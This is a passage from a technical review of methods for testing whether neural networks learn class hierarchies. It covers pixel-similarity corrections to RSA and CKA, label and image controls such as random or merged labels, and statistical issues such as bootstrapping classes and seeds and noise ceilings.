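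No score worked reliably beyond the fourth block. In the last three blocks, the trained pairs looked much less alike than the random ones. Cui and colleagues suggest that the deeper features really do differ because the two datasets contain different classes. They also suspect that the effect of the pixels is no longer simply additive at that depth. They tried subtracting the previous layer's table instead of the pixel table. With shuffled weights, this raised detection by CKA in the fifth block from 4% to 78%, but with noisy weights it lowered detection in the fourth block from 100% to 42%. Subtracting the previous layer's table also removes whatever the network had learned in earlier layers, which is a serious limitation for class hierarchies because researchers usually read them from the penultimate layer.

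The correction helped most when the networks had processed different datasets. For language models trained further on English, Spanish, Polish or Russian, it raised the rank correlation between language similarity and network similarity from −0.23 to 0.72. Cui and colleagues expect plain and corrected CKA to lead to similar conclusions when all networks process the same images, as in most hierarchy studies.

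### Correcting a comparison with WordNet

All these tests compare networks with each other. To test a class hierarchy, the analyst replaces the second network's table with the reference hierarchy's, and the image tables with class similarity matrices. Regressing both the network's table and WordNet's on the pixel table, with an intercept, and correlating the residuals gives the partial correlation. It can be computed from three ordinary correlations:

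$$r_{NW\cdot P} = \frac{r_{NW} - r_{NP}\,r_{PW}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{NP}^2)(1-r_{PW}^2)}}$$

where $N$ stands for the network, $W$ for WordNet and $P$ for pixels. Suppose the correlation is 0.6 between network and WordNet, 0.3 between pixels and WordNet, and 0.5 between network and pixels. Pixel similarity alone would produce a correlation of 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 between network and WordNet. Subtracting this from 0.6 leaves 0.45. The denominator allows for the smaller variation left in both tables:

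$$\frac{0.6 - 0.5\times 0.3}{\sqrt{(1-0.25)(1-0.09)}} = \frac{0.45}{0.826} \approx 0.54$$

Most of the agreement with WordNet therefore remains after the correction. For the same numbers, the training gap against pixels, which is how much better the network matches WordNet than pixels do, is 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3. The partial correlation instead shows whether the network matches WordNet in ways that pixel similarity does not predict.

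A partial correlation above zero does not show that the network learned the extra structure, because convolution and pooling could produce it without training. For example, an untrained CNN might correlate at 0.9 with pixels and 0.35 with WordNet, which gives a partial correlation of 0.19. The corrected score therefore needs its own untrained baseline, and here the trained network's 0.54 would be compared with 0.19.

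Applying the same formula to ranks instead of raw similarities gives a partial rank correlation. This helps with random networks, whose similarities can vary nonlinearly with pixel similarity.

### Unique and shared parts

Variance partitioning uses the same three correlations to divide up the variation in the network's table. The analyst predicts the table from WordNet alone, from pixels alone and from both together. Each prediction explains a share of the variance, $R^2$. With one predictor this is the squared correlation, so WordNet explains 0.36 and pixels explain 0.25. Together they explain

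$$R^2_{WP} = \frac{r_{NW}^2 + r_{NP}^2 - 2\,r_{NW}\,r_{NP}\,r_{PW}}{1-r_{PW}^2} = \frac{0.36+0.25-0.18}{0.91} \approx 0.47$$

The two separate shares add up to 0.61, so 0.14 has been counted twice.

| Part of the network's table | Calculation | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|
| Explained only by WordNet | 0.47 − 0.25 | 22% |
| Explained only by pixels | 0.47 − 0.36 | 11% |
| Explained by either | 0.61 − 0.47 | 14% |
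| Explained by neither | 1 − 0.47 | 53% |

The disputed 14% is shared between WordNet and pixel similarity, and might arise because furry animals look alike and are also grouped together in WordNet. Correlations cannot show whether the network groups these animals by appearance or by category. Jozwik and colleagues faced the same difficulty when they compared category labels with visible features. An analyst can instead report that WordNet explains between 22% and 36% of the network's table, depending on whether the shared part is counted.

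The "shared" part can be negative, so its name is slightly misleading. Suppose pixels correlated at 0.5 with the network but had no correlation with WordNet. Adding pixels would then raise the explained variance from 0.36 to 0.48, and the shared part would be −0.12. Pixels would improve the prediction by cancelling a part of the network's table that WordNet's table lacks.

### Removing too much

Treating pixel similarity as a confounder assumes that it is a nuisance, but it may be part of the explanation for a class hierarchy. Animals look alike partly because they have similar bodies, and a network may learn to group them by strengthening that resemblance.

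Suppose pixel similarity is 0.60 for every pair of classes within a group and 0.50 for every pair between groups, and that after training the network's similarities for these pairs are 0.90 and 0.10. The network's similarities equal eight times the pixel similarities minus 3.9, so the regression leaves a residual of zero. Yet training has increased the difference between within-group and between-group similarity from 0.10 in the pixels to 0.80 in the network.

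Zero is the right answer if the analyst wants to know whether the network contains groups that pixels lack, but not if the question is whether training strengthened the groups. A rank correlation would also miss that change, because all within-group pairs rank above between-group pairs in both tables. The within-minus-between score $\Delta$ would show it.

Cui and colleagues accept that input similarity should sometimes be left in, as in some neuroscience applications. The case for keeping it seems at least as strong here, since visual resemblance is one of the suspected sources of the hierarchy.

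### Removing too little

The opposite error, removing too little, is probably more common, because a table of pixel similarities holds only a small part of the information in the pixels. It weighs every pixel equally, whereas a network can select a few useful patterns. For example, suppose images are described by 32 independent on–off features, and a network's similarities depend on just one of them. That feature makes up only 1/32 of the input similarity, so the two tables would correlate at $1/\sqrt{32}$, or 0.18, and regression would remove 3% of the variance in the network's table. The rest would appear to be structure beyond the pixels, even though it is a very simple grouping by a feature plainly visible in the input.

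Similarity in texture and shape also remains after the correction. Two photographs of fur can have unrelated pixel values at every position, so their pixel similarity is low and the correction subtracts little. A random CNN with global pooling may still give them similar features.

Subtracting a straight-line fit can also fail to remove all of the effect of pixel similarity. In a wide random ReLU network without biases, pixel cosines of 0, 0.5 and 0.9 become about 0.87, 0.90 and 0.96 after ten layers. The curve is almost three times as steep between the last two points as between the first two, so a straight line can't fully capture it. Every such network has the same curve, which might help explain why deep random networks still looked alike after the correction, although ResNets are more complicated than these networks. Cui and colleagues found that adding polynomial terms barely improved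 the fit, but they tested this on a trained ResNet.

Noise in the pixel table has a similar effect. Suppose a network and WordNet are related only through pixel similarity. If the true correlation is 0.8 between network and pixels and 0.5 between pixels and WordNet, then it is 0.4 between network and WordNet, and the true partial correlation controlling for pixels is zero. If half the variance in the measured pixel table is noise from having too few images per class, the two correlations with pixels fall to 0.57 and 0.35. The partial correlation then rises to 0.26, and the analyst would wrongly conclude that the network and WordNet share structure beyond pixel similarity.

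The regression can also include control tables built from spatial frequencies, GIST or an untrained network. The untrained network is the most useful of these because it includes the effects of convolution and pooling. But each extra table increases the risk of removing real structure, and ten classes give only 45 pairs, so several controls can fit part of the trained network's table by chance.

### What the similarity scores respond to

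Recent work raises the more basic problem that a network's similarity table can change even when its abilities do not, and no pixel correction addresses this.

*Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth, 2026) gives an example with four artificial neurons that respond to directions on a circle. The neurons' preferred directions are 90 degrees apart, and the whole set can be rotated. A linear readout can recover the direction perfectly at every rotation, but the similarity between the responses to two directions at right angles varies from 0 to 0.5 with the rotation. Cui and colleagues' regression would not remove this variation, because two directions at right angles have an input similarity of 0, and subtracting any multiple of 0 leaves the similarity between the responses unchanged.

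*Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) reaches a related conclusion about deep linear networks. RSA reliably reflects what such a network computes only when an added constraint allows only one similarity table.

Redundant features also distort similarity scores. Suppose a network has one feature for "animal" and one for "green", and a frog has both. The frog's dot product is 1 with a dog and 1 with a fern. If the network had four copies of the green feature, the dot product with the fern would be 4, although a linear classifier could make the same classifications with either version. Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, separate the similarity table into a core that the task requires and a remainder due to such redundancy. They prove that the remainder can dominate the raw RSA score, and derive similar results for CKA. Removing the remainder requires correcting the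 features themselves, for example by merging duplicates.

Some learned features also affect the table much more than others. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network that learned to output two properties of its input, one easy and one hard. It made no errors on either with new data, but the easy property accounted for over 50% of the variance in the penultimate layer and the hard one for about 5%. Under RSA, this network looked much like one trained only on the easy property and very unlike one trained only on the hard property. A network could therefore learn a class grouping that is hard to compute and still get a low hierarchy score. Subtracting pixel similarity would not reliably reveal the grouping because, as with the 32 features, the easy property may be only a small part of overall pixel similarity.

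Switching between RSA and CKA does not solve these problems, and may matter less than which classes are chosen. *Shared representations in brains and models reveal a two-route cortical organization* (2025) found that CKA gave more weight to broad, dominant patterns, but that the two measures still correlated at 0.91 across brain regions. Khaous and Wisniewski (2026), in *A Better Metric Will Not Save You*, tested speech models against the measured acoustics of vowels. Trained models had a median RSA score of 0.90, fixed spectral features 0.85 and untrained networks 0.50. The advantage of trained models over spectral features kept its sign and rough size under RSA, CKA and a third measure. But drawing different sets of five English vowels changed the measured gap by 0.146 on average, more than twice the 0.055 gap under study.

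Their reference is a physical property of sound, which favours spectral features, so their scores do not carry over to WordNet. Their result on merging categories is more relevant to class hierarchies. Combining 28 English vowel categories into 12 raised the scores of the weakest representations by 0.12 and the strongest by only 0.03. The gap between a strong trained model and its untrained versions shrank from 0.317 to 0.224. Scoring only the division between animals and artefacts could likewise make an untrained image network look closer to a trained one, with or without a pixel correction.

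## Controls that change the training instead of removing it

If a trained network's hierarchy score is higher than its untrained copy's, training mattered, but the network may not have learned how kinds of object are related. For example, if training produces a sharper detector for fur, the network's representations of all furry animals move closer together and away from those of vehicles, although the network has learned only a texture. A better detector for grass or sky could have a similar effect.

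The score can rise even when training adds no new feature. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained small networks like the one in *Representation biases* on an easy property (the value of one input) and a hard one (whether the sum of four other inputs was odd). A linear classifier could read the easy property from an untrained network's penultimate layer with at least 98% accuracy. Yet the variation due to this property kept growing during training, long after the network's output for it was correct, and it grew most while the network was learning the hard property. If the easy property were "furry", the training gap would be positive, but training would only have amplified a feature the untrained network already had.

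To find out what a network learned, researchers can keep the training and change one ingredient, either the labels or the images.

### Why ordinary labels favour no tree

For an image of class $y$, the cross-entropy loss is

$$-\log\frac{e^{s_y}}{\sum_k e^{s_k}}$$

The sum treats all classes alike. If someone swaps the names "dog" and "truck" throughout the training set, swapping the two classes' readout weights and constants gives exactly the same loss for every image, with the same features. The random starting weights do not favour any output unit, so training on the renamed data is as likely to produce any particular set of features as training on the original data.

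The labels alone therefore can't explain why dogs end up nearer to cats than to trucks. That must come from the images and how the architecture processes them. Learning then amplifies some of the similarities between images. Labels still matter because they determine which images belong together, and so which differences the network can discard.

*Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?* (Yang, Steinhardt and Hu, 2023) reviews work on a simplified model that treats each image's feature vector as a free variable, so the loss doesn't depend on the pixels. Several groups have proved that the solution is neural collapse, in which the class means are all equally far apart, so the labels alone produce no class hierarchy.

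### Why broad distinctions come first

In *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018) worked out how learning selects and amplifies structure in a simpler setting, a linear network with two layers of weights. The input identifies an item, such as a canary, and the output lists its properties, such as "can fly". A singular value decomposition splits the correlations between items and properties into separate distinctions, each with a strength $s$.

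Suppose dog and cat share three properties, truck and ship share three others, and each item also has two of its own. The distinction between animals and vehicles is then twice as strong as the one between dog and cat. If a distinction starts at a small value $\epsilon$, the network has almost fully learned it after the time

$$t = \frac{\tau}{s}\ln\frac{s}{\epsilon}$$

where $\tau$ sets the overall speed. For $\epsilon = 0.01$, a distinction of strength 2 takes $2.6\tau$ and one of strength 1 takes $4.6\tau$. At time $2\tau$, the network has learned 94% of the broad distinction and 36% of the narrow one. A network with a single layer of weights would have learned 87% of both. The difference arises because each layer's updates are multiplied by the other layer's weights, so a distinction that gets ahead also grows faster.

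In this theory, the hierarchy is in the outputs, and the inputs are nearly uncorrelated. An image classifier instead has related images as inputs and unrelated labels as outputs. If its inputs were uncorrelated too, all distinctions would be equally strong and no hierarchy would form.

The equations still suggest how a tree could start from the images. While the weights are small, learning depends almost entirely on the correlations between inputs and outputs. With class labels and centred images, these correlations are proportional to the class means of the pixels. A deep linear classifier would therefore first learn the largest differences between the classes' average images, which a pixel baseline also measures. CNNs are not linear, so this is only a rough guide to how they learn.

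Lampinen and colleagues found that properties learned earlier tend to account for more of the variation in a network's features, even when the network eventually predicts all of them equally well. When they trained the network on the hard property first, the easy one still accounted for more of the variation, but by a smaller margin. The top branches of a tree may therefore stand out partly because the network learned them first.

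### How human categories can still get in

The symmetry argument applies to class names, but people also choose which classes to include. According to *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (2018), ImageNet has 59 classes of birds, about 45 of fruits, vegetables and prepared dishes, and only 10 of cars. A network trained on it must distinguish 1,711 pairs of bird classes but only 45 pairs of car classes, so training should favor features for birds. Frequency alone can also matter. In Lampinen and colleagues' small networks, a property present in 10% of the examples explained less of the variation than an equally difficult one present in half of them.

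Choosing unequal numbers of classes from each branch can change the score even if the features stay the same. Suppose the centres of two groups are 2 units apart, and each class lies 1 unit from its group's centre in its own direction. With many classes split equally between the groups, two centred class means from the same group have a cosine of 0.50. If 90% of the classes belong to one group, the overall mean moves towards that group, and the cosine falls to 0.04 within the large group and rises to 0.76 within the small one. Using equal numbers of classes from each branch, in both training and scoring, avoids this problem.

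Labelling errors between related classes break the symmetry directly. If 10% of husky photographs are labelled "malamute" and 10% of malamute photographs are labelled "husky", a network that can tell the breeds apart does best by assigning a husky photograph probabilities of 0.9 for husky and 0.1 for malamute. The target probabilities for the two breeds have a cosine similarity of 0.22, compared with 0 for husky and truck. ImageNet's "tiger cat" class, which also contains tabbies and tigers, could have this effect. Errors spread evenly over all classes would not break the symmetry, because they affect every pair equally. Retraining with corrected labels would show how much of the tree depends on errors between related classes.

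Captions depart further from the symmetry. "Dog" and "cat" both occur with words such as "fur" and "pet", so text alone can relate them. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) attributes the hierarchical arrangement of concepts in language models to such co-occurrence. A tree in a network trained on images with captions may therefore come partly from language, and comparing it with an untrained network cannot separate that part from what the network learned from images.

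Brain recordings can also supply relations between classes. *Human-like Cognitive Generalization for Large Models via Brain-in-the-loop Supervision* (2025) compared models trained with and without human brain signals as extra supervision, using 50 concepts absent from training. Only the models trained with brain signals had class similarity matrices that closely matched WordNet.

### What each control can show

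The symmetry argument suggests several controls. In each, the analyst retrains the same architecture with one change and scores the hierarchy as usual.

| Control | If the hierarchy survives | If it vanishes |
|---|---|---|
| Random labels | It does not depend on labels that match the images | It needs meaningful labels, or memorisation has hidden it |
| Arbitrarily merged classes | The images outweigh labels that cut across the tree | The labels determine which classes end up together |
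| Coarse labels only | Branches that the labels do not specify come from the images | Those branches need finer labels |
| No labels | The images and the substitute task are enough | It needs class labels, or a better substitute task |
| Equalised colour or background | It does not depend on that property alone | It depended on that property, or the change damaged other information |

### Random labels

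*Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) showed that standard image classifiers can fit random labels perfectly. Such a network is trained on real images, but the labels contain no information about classes.

Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2020), in *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?*, trained a VGG16 network on 20,000 CIFAR-10 images with random labels and then on 25,000 different images. Before the second round, they scaled the weights back to their original size, because training usually enlarges the weights, which can speed up later learning. In some settings the network still learned the second set faster than a fresh network did, whether the new labels were real or random.

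They traced part of the benefit to the first layer, whose filters had come to vary along the principal components of small image patches. Their proof, for idealised Gaussian images, relies on symmetry. Neither the starting weights nor random labels favour any direction, so any preference must come from the statistics of the images. In experiments on CIFAR-10, they found the same alignment with random and real labels.

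Maennel and colleagues then built filters for a small CNN from image statistics, without training them. After 100 steps of training, the network's test accuracy was 40% when all three convolutional layers started with these filters, compared with 31% when they started with standard random filters. After 1,000 steps, the accuracies were 56% and 53%. The constructed filters performed as well as layers taken from a network trained on random labels. Part of the gap between trained and untrained networks may therefore come from filters that fit natural images better, rather than from anything learned about classes. The researchers did not measure hierarchy scores, but constructed filters would be a useful extra baseline for them.

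The deeper layers of a random-label network are harder to interpret. Maennel and colleagues found that these layers became specialised to the memorised images, and in some settings many of their units stopped responding to new ones. If such a network reached full neural collapse, the training images of each real class would be spread evenly over all the random labels, so the real class means would nearly coincide. The absence of a class tree would then reflect memorisation, so the analyst should also score earlier layers and use images not in the training set.

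Training on random labels may also change the features less than training on true labels. *Similarity of Pre-trained and Fine-tuned Representations* (2022) found that randomizing more of the CIFAR-10 labels reduced the change during training, especially in early layers. Gu and Tresp (2019), in *Neural Network Memorization Dissection*, concluded that networks have "One way to Learn and N ways to Memorize". Random-label networks may therefore differ from one another, so an analyst should train several.

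### Arbitrarily merged classes

Yang and colleagues merged the ten CIFAR-10 classes into five paired labels: aeroplane with dog, automobile with frog, bird with horse, cat with ship, and deer with truck. Four of the five pairs join a vehicle with an animal, so the labels conflict with a human-like class hierarchy.

During training of a ResNet-18, the images first clustered by their original class and only later by their merged label. Even after the network fitted the training labels perfectly, images of the same original class remained closer together than images that shared only a merged label. The researchers split each merged class into two clusters without using the original labels, then trained a linear classifier on the ten resulting groups. This classifier reached over 93% accuracy on the original ten classes, about the same as a normally trained ResNet-18. The best result for frozen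 random features on CIFAR-10 in Xue and Roshan's study was 76.4%, so training probably sharpened distinctions that were absent from the training labels.

This shows that the network kept dogs apart from aeroplanes, but not that it placed dogs near cats. A further test could subtract the animal's class mean from the vehicle's in each of the four mixed pairs. If the four differences pointed in similar directions, the network would have kept a general distinction between animals and vehicles despite its labels.

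Yang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 using only the labels for its 20 official superclasses, each of which contains five related classes. In one vehicle superclass, bicycles and motorcycles were mixed together but separate from buses, pickup trucks and trains. Crabs and lobsters were also mixed together but separate from the other invertebrates in their superclass. The superclass labels contained no information about either grouping. When they merged classes at random instead, the original classes within each merged class were much better separated.

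The evidence for these finer groups comes from t-SNE plots, which can distort the distances between clusters, and the researchers did not score the groups against a reference hierarchy. The merged-class result appeared in ResNet and DenseNet but not in VGG, and it was stronger under some training settings than others.

### Coarse labels

With coarse labels, some pairs of fine classes share a label and others don't. If huskies and poodles share the label "dog", training teaches the network to group them. Therefore, only groups broader or finer than the labels can test whether structure comes from the images.

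In *What makes ImageNet good for transfer learning?*, Huh, Agrawal and Efros (2016) trained AlexNet on the ImageNet photographs with either the full 1,000 classes or 127 coarser ones from WordNet, then trained the networks further on other tasks.

| Starting weights | Object detection (average precision) | Scene classification (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on 1,000 classes | 58.3 | 52.2% |
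| Trained on 127 classes | 55.5 | 48.7% |
| Random | 41.3 | 35.7% |

Training on the 127 classes gave about four fifths of the improvement over random weights on both tasks. The resulting network could also tell apart fine classes that it had never been trained to separate, with nearest-neighbour accuracy only about 15% lower than that of a network trained on all 1,000 classes.

Huh and colleagues also tested whether training on fine classes produces broad groups. For each group, they compared how accurately the network recognised the group with how accurately it recognised the members on average. The difference was large for mammals, birds and fruit, whose members look alike, but not for tools and home appliances, whose members do not. This fits the view that the tree comes from visual resemblance. But group size can also affect the measure. If mammals made up 200 of the 1,000 classes and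 tools only 10, errors spread at random would land in the correct group about 20% of the time for mammals and 1% for tools.

*Learning Hierarchical Visual Representations in Deep Neural Networks Using Hierarchical Linguistic Labels* (Peterson, Soulos and colleagues, 2018) compared two Inception v3 networks, one trained on fine labels such as "Dalmatian" and the other on everyday labels such as "dog". The everyday labels grouped the 1,000 ImageNet classes into 308. The network trained on everyday labels explained 57% of the variance in human similarity ratings for pairs of images, compared with 38% for the network trained on fine labels. The everyday-label network's tree separated natural from artificial things, although no label named either group. The fine-label network's tree had no clear structure.

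The broad split cannot have come from the names of the everyday classes. But the tree had a third main branch, for dogs, which Peterson and colleagues attribute to dogs making up over 10% of ImageNet. The comparison between the two networks is also imperfect, because the researchers trained one from scratch and downloaded the other. They note that in an earlier study, a different network trained only on fine labels showed a similar match with people.

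### Training without labels

*Look, Listen and Learn* (2017) trained networks without class labels, by having them judge whether a video frame and a sound clip belonged together. The researchers then looked for units that strongly preferred one of 34 kinds of action. The trained vision network had such units for 10 actions and the trained sound network for 11, while each untrained network had them for only one. With a lower threshold, the counts rose to 23 and 20 in the trained networks and 4 and 3 in the untrained ones.

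Class-related features can thus emerge without class labels. But the sound may have provided information about the actions, since videos of people playing guitars look and sound alike. The units also show only that the network distinguished some actions, not that it grouped related ones.

Other label-free methods treat every photograph as its own class. *Weakly Supervised Representation Learning with Coarse Labels* (2020) added 11 coarse labels to such a method. The share of photographs whose nearest neighbor in feature space belonged to the same ImageNet class rose from 42.8% to 51.4%, so the coarse labels helped with distinctions much finer than their own.

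Training without labels still involves human choices. Many label-free methods train a network to give similar features to altered copies of a photograph, such as cropped or recoloured versions. The choice of alterations determines which differences the network is trained to ignore. Maennel and colleagues left such alterations out of their random-label experiments because they consider them a weak form of supervision. A label-free network trained to ignore colour may produce a tree that depends less on colour than a classifier's does, even if both networks use the same photographs.

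### Equalised colour and background

Altering the images can show which visual property the hierarchy depends on, which none of the label controls does. To test colour, the analyst can convert all the images to greyscale or adjust them so that every class has the same distribution of colours. To test background, the analyst can cut out the objects and place them on backgrounds drawn from one common pool. The network has to be trained on the altered images. The greyscale and recolouring tests of Alsallakh and of Fröhlich and their colleagues altered only the images given to networks that were already trained, so unfamiliar colours may have caused some of the changes.

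The opposite control keeps only colour. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* included a test that shuffled each image's pixels in a different random order, which destroys shapes, textures and backgrounds but preserves the mix of colours. The networks could still fit these training images. Running the hierarchy analysis on such a network, with new images shuffled the same way, would show how much of the tree a network can learn from colour alone.

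Lampinen and colleagues trained networks to report the colour, texture and shape of objects in generated images where these properties varied independently. Colour was the easiest property to learn and shape the hardest in both plain CNNs and ResNets. But in the last pooling layer, colour dominated in the plain CNNs and shape dominated in the ResNets. Both preferences were weaker in the penultimate layer. In a harder task with three objects in each image, both architectures favoured colour and texture over shape.

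Even if equalising colour made a plain CNN's tree disappear, the network might still contain the shape information needed to separate animals from vehicles. Training a linear classifier on its features, with some animal and vehicle classes held out for testing, would help show whether it does.

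## How large a gap justifies crediting learning

Before crediting learning with a training gap, an analyst has to judge whether the gap would appear again with other classes, images and seeds, and whether it is large enough to matter. A p-value helps only with the first judgment.

### Significant gaps and large gaps

Suppose training raises a hierarchy score by 0.005 on average, and the gain varies between architectures with a standard deviation of 0.02. The test statistic for $n$ architectures is the average gain divided by its standard error:

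$$t = \frac{0.005}{0.02/\sqrt{n}}$$

| Architectures | $t$ | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.8 | 0.45 |
| 79 | 2.2 | 0.03 |
| 1,000 | 7.9 | below 0.001 |

The gain is equally small in all three rows. With enough networks, almost any gap becomes significant.

A large difference can also fail to reach statistical significance. Mahner and colleagues compared two families of label-free training methods using ten ResNet-50 networks. The families' average universality differed by 1.76 standard deviations, a large effect by the usual conventions, but the corrected p-value was 0.065.

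Mahner and colleagues report p-values below 0.001 for the gaps between trained and untrained networks in predicting human choices and monkey recordings. Their test treats each of the 162 models as independent evidence, although 25 of them share the same architecture and training images. Averaging the trained models of each architecture and comparing the result with its untrained version would give a more trustworthy p-value.

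Beating chance is even weaker evidence. *Statistical inference on representational geometries* (Schütt, Kipnis and colleagues, 2023), a paper on statistical methods for RSA, calls the test against chance a low bar, because physically similar images tend to have similar representations in any system. It recommends comparing a model with rival models and with the noise ceiling instead.

### The untrained share depends on the measure

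One way to express size is to ask how much of the trained network's score was already there before training. If $F$ is the score expected by chance (the floor), $U$ the untrained score and $T$ the trained score, the untrained share is

$$\frac{U-F}{T-F}$$

Mahner and colleagues publish the averages in the next table but not the shares, which are a recalculation from those averages.

| Measure | Floor | Untrained | Trained | Untrained share |
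|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universality (shared dimensions) | 0.030 | 0.047 | 0.196 | 10% |
| Odd-one-out accuracy | 0.333 | 0.352 | 0.438 | 18% |
| Correlation with monkey IT | 0 | 0.162 | 0.355 | 46% |

The same study therefore supports saying that "a tenth" or "almost half" was there before training, depending on the measure. The measures use the features differently, which may explain some of the gap. To predict IT activity, the researchers fitted a weight to each of a network's 50 dimensions, so the prediction could rely on the few that were useful. The odd-one-out test used the similarities without fitting any weights.

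The size of the gap also depends on whether it is measured in correlation or in variance explained, which is the correlation squared. Squaring the two IT averages gives about 0.026 and 0.126, which lowers the untrained average from 46% of the trained average to 21%.

The untrained share also depends on whether chance is subtracted from the odd-one-out scores. Without that subtraction, it would be 0.352/0.438, or 80%, instead of 18%. The choice of trained models has a smaller effect. The nine models that Mahner and colleagues used to study further training on human judgments had an accuracy of 0.480 before that training, which would make the untrained share 13%.

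None of these measures scores a class hierarchy, but the percentages show that a claim such as "most of the structure is learned" means little without a stated measure, scale and baseline.

### Uncertainty from classes, images and seeds

A measured gap depends on four samples, each of which could have turned out differently.

| Source of variation | How to estimate its effect |
|---|---|
| Images | Resample the photographs within each class |
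| Classes | Resample whole classes |
| Initialisation seeds | Draw new random weights for the untrained network |
| Training seeds | Train again from new starting weights and with the images in a new order |

The uncertainty that comes from the choice of classes is easy to overlook because just ten classes give 45 pairs in a similarity table. Suppose the similarity of classes $i$ and $j$ is $a_i + a_j$, where $a_i$ is the tendency of class $i$ to resemble other classes, and these tendencies vary independently with variance $\sigma^2$. The average over all pairs is then twice the average of the ten tendencies, so its variance is $4\sigma^2/10$, or $0.4\sigma^2$. Treating the 45 pairs as independent would give a variance of $2\sigma^2/45$, or $0.044\sigma^2$, and so a standard error a third of the correct size.

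The remedy is to bootstrap the classes. The analyst draws ten classes at random from the original ten, allowing repeats, and recomputes the gap between the trained and untrained scores for the drawn classes. After a few thousand draws, the spread of the gaps estimates how much the result depends on the choice of classes. On average, a draw contains 6.5 different classes, and 4.5 of its 45 pairs match a class with itself. Schütt and colleagues exclude these self-pairs, which would raise every score.

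This procedure differs from shuffling class names, which tests whether one table is related to the reference at all. *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* illustrates both with brain scans from four people. It shuffles image labels to test whether each model is related to the brain data, and bootstraps the images to compare the models with each other.

Schütt and colleagues simulated what happens when researchers ignore this source of variation. They built two models that performed equally well over 1,000 conditions (the images or other items in an experiment), then drew a smaller set of them for each simulated study. Tests that allowed only for differences between the people studied wrongly favored one model far more often than the intended 5% of the time. The error rate grew with the number of people and reached 60% with 40. One model is nearly always slightly better on the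 conditions drawn for a study, and measuring more people makes that chance difference look more certain.

In a study of class hierarchies, training runs take the place of human subjects, and classes are the conditions. Scoring forty trained and forty untrained networks on the same ten classes could give a very small standard error, but the result might not hold for other classes. In the simulations, tests that also resampled the conditions kept false positives below 5%. The bootstrap estimated the uncertainty accurately with about 40 or more conditions and overestimated it with fewer. With the ten classes of CIFAR-10, an analyst who resamples classes is therefore more likely to miss a real gap than to report a false one.

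Resampling classes is unnecessary if the claim covers only the classes in the study. Schütt and colleagues give the example of research on finger movements, where the experiment includes all five fingers and there are no others to generalise to. Likewise, a claim about only the ten CIFAR-10 classes doesn't require resampling them, though a claim about animals and vehicles in general does. The bootstrap also assumes that the classes are a random sample of the kind of class the claim is about. ImageNet's 59 bird classes were not chosen independently, so resampling whole branches, such as all birds together, would give a more realistic interval for a claim about objects in general.

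### Combining classes and seeds

An analyst who wants to generalise to new classes and new training runs might resample both at once. Schütt and colleagues show that this overestimates the uncertainty, because it counts the noise three times. Noise here includes any tendency of particular seeds to do well on particular classes. They correct the estimate by also resampling each factor alone:

$$\hat\sigma^2_{\text{corrected}} = 2\left(\hat\sigma^2_{\text{seeds}} + \hat\sigma^2_{\text{classes}}\right) - \hat\sigma^2_{\text{both}}$$

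Suppose seeds contribute 1 unit of variance to the measured gap, classes 4 and noise 2, for a true total of 7. Resampling only the seeds gives 1 + 2 = 3, because the noise comes along with them. Resampling only the classes gives 4 + 2 = 6, and resampling both gives 1 + 4 + 3 × 2 = 11. The formula returns 2 × (3 + 6) − 11 = 7. (The exact version has small additional corrections for the number of seeds and classes.)

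By the same breakdown, doubling the number of seeds would halve the seed and noise parts and reduce the total from 7 to 5.5. Doubling the number of classes instead would reduce the total to 4.

Bootstrapping over only a few seeds can overstate significance. If all five training runs show a positive gap, every bootstrap sample of those runs also has a positive average, so the gap seems significant at any threshold. But if positive and negative gaps were equally likely, all five would still be positive in about one in 32 studies. Schütt and colleagues therefore prefer a t-test that uses the bootstrap only to estimate the variance. When two factors vary, they base the test's degrees of freedom on the smaller sample. With five seeds, the gap must then exceed 2.78 standard errors to be significant at the 5% level, compared with 1.96 for a large sample.

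### Noise ceilings

A gap of 0.10 means more if the highest possible score is 0.50 than if it is 1. When the reference comes from people, that maximum is below 1, because people disagree about which classes are alike and answer inconsistently.

Schütt and colleagues estimate an upper and a lower bound on the noise ceiling. For the upper bound, they find the table that best fits all the participants, usually the average of their rescaled tables, and score it against each participant's table. This bound is too high because the average includes each participant's own noise. For the lower bound, they score each participant's table against the average of the others, which gives too low a value because that average is itself noisy.

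Suppose any two people's tables correlate at 0.5 because each table is the same underlying pattern plus independent noise. A model that captured the pattern perfectly would correlate at $\sqrt{0.5}$, or 0.71, with each person.

| People | Lower bound | Perfect model | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.82 |
| 20 | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.72 |

A trained network that scores 0.60 might be close to perfect or well short of it with three people, but it clearly falls short with 20.

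WordNet distances are the same each time, so they have no noise of this kind. The relevant maximum is then the highest score the measure allows. In the six-class example, tied ranks limited the rank correlation to 0.85.

Mahner and colleagues calculated a ceiling for universality by splitting each model's similarity table into dimensions five times, from different random starting points, and measuring how well the resulting dimensions matched. The median match was 0.84. They call this a "liberal upper bound" because only the starting point changed between runs, not the network. Retraining the same architecture would probably produce less similar dimensions and a lower ceiling.

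Setting the ceiling too high makes the contribution of learning look smaller. The trained networks average 0.196, which is 19% of the way from the untrained average of 0.047 to the ceiling of 0.84. If retraining showed that the real ceiling was 0.50, the same networks would be 33% of the way there.

The monkey recordings have their own ceiling. Mahner and colleagues estimated it at each site as the square root of the agreement between two halves of the repeated recordings, and the median was 0.71 for one animal and 0.83 for the other. These values come from 100 images that the monkeys saw about 30 times each. If they saw the other images less often, their responses to those images would be noisier and the real ceiling lower.

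### Four possible rules

Neither Mahner and colleagues nor Schütt and colleagues set a minimum gap for crediting learning. An analyst could defend using any of four rules.

One option is to credit learning for **any statistically significant difference from the untrained network**. This rule needs no arbitrary minimum gap, and it directly tests whether training changed the score. If each trained network is compared with its own starting weights, the gap is the effect of training that network. But significance depends on the amount of data as much as on the size of the gap, so a large study could credit learning for a gain of 0.005.

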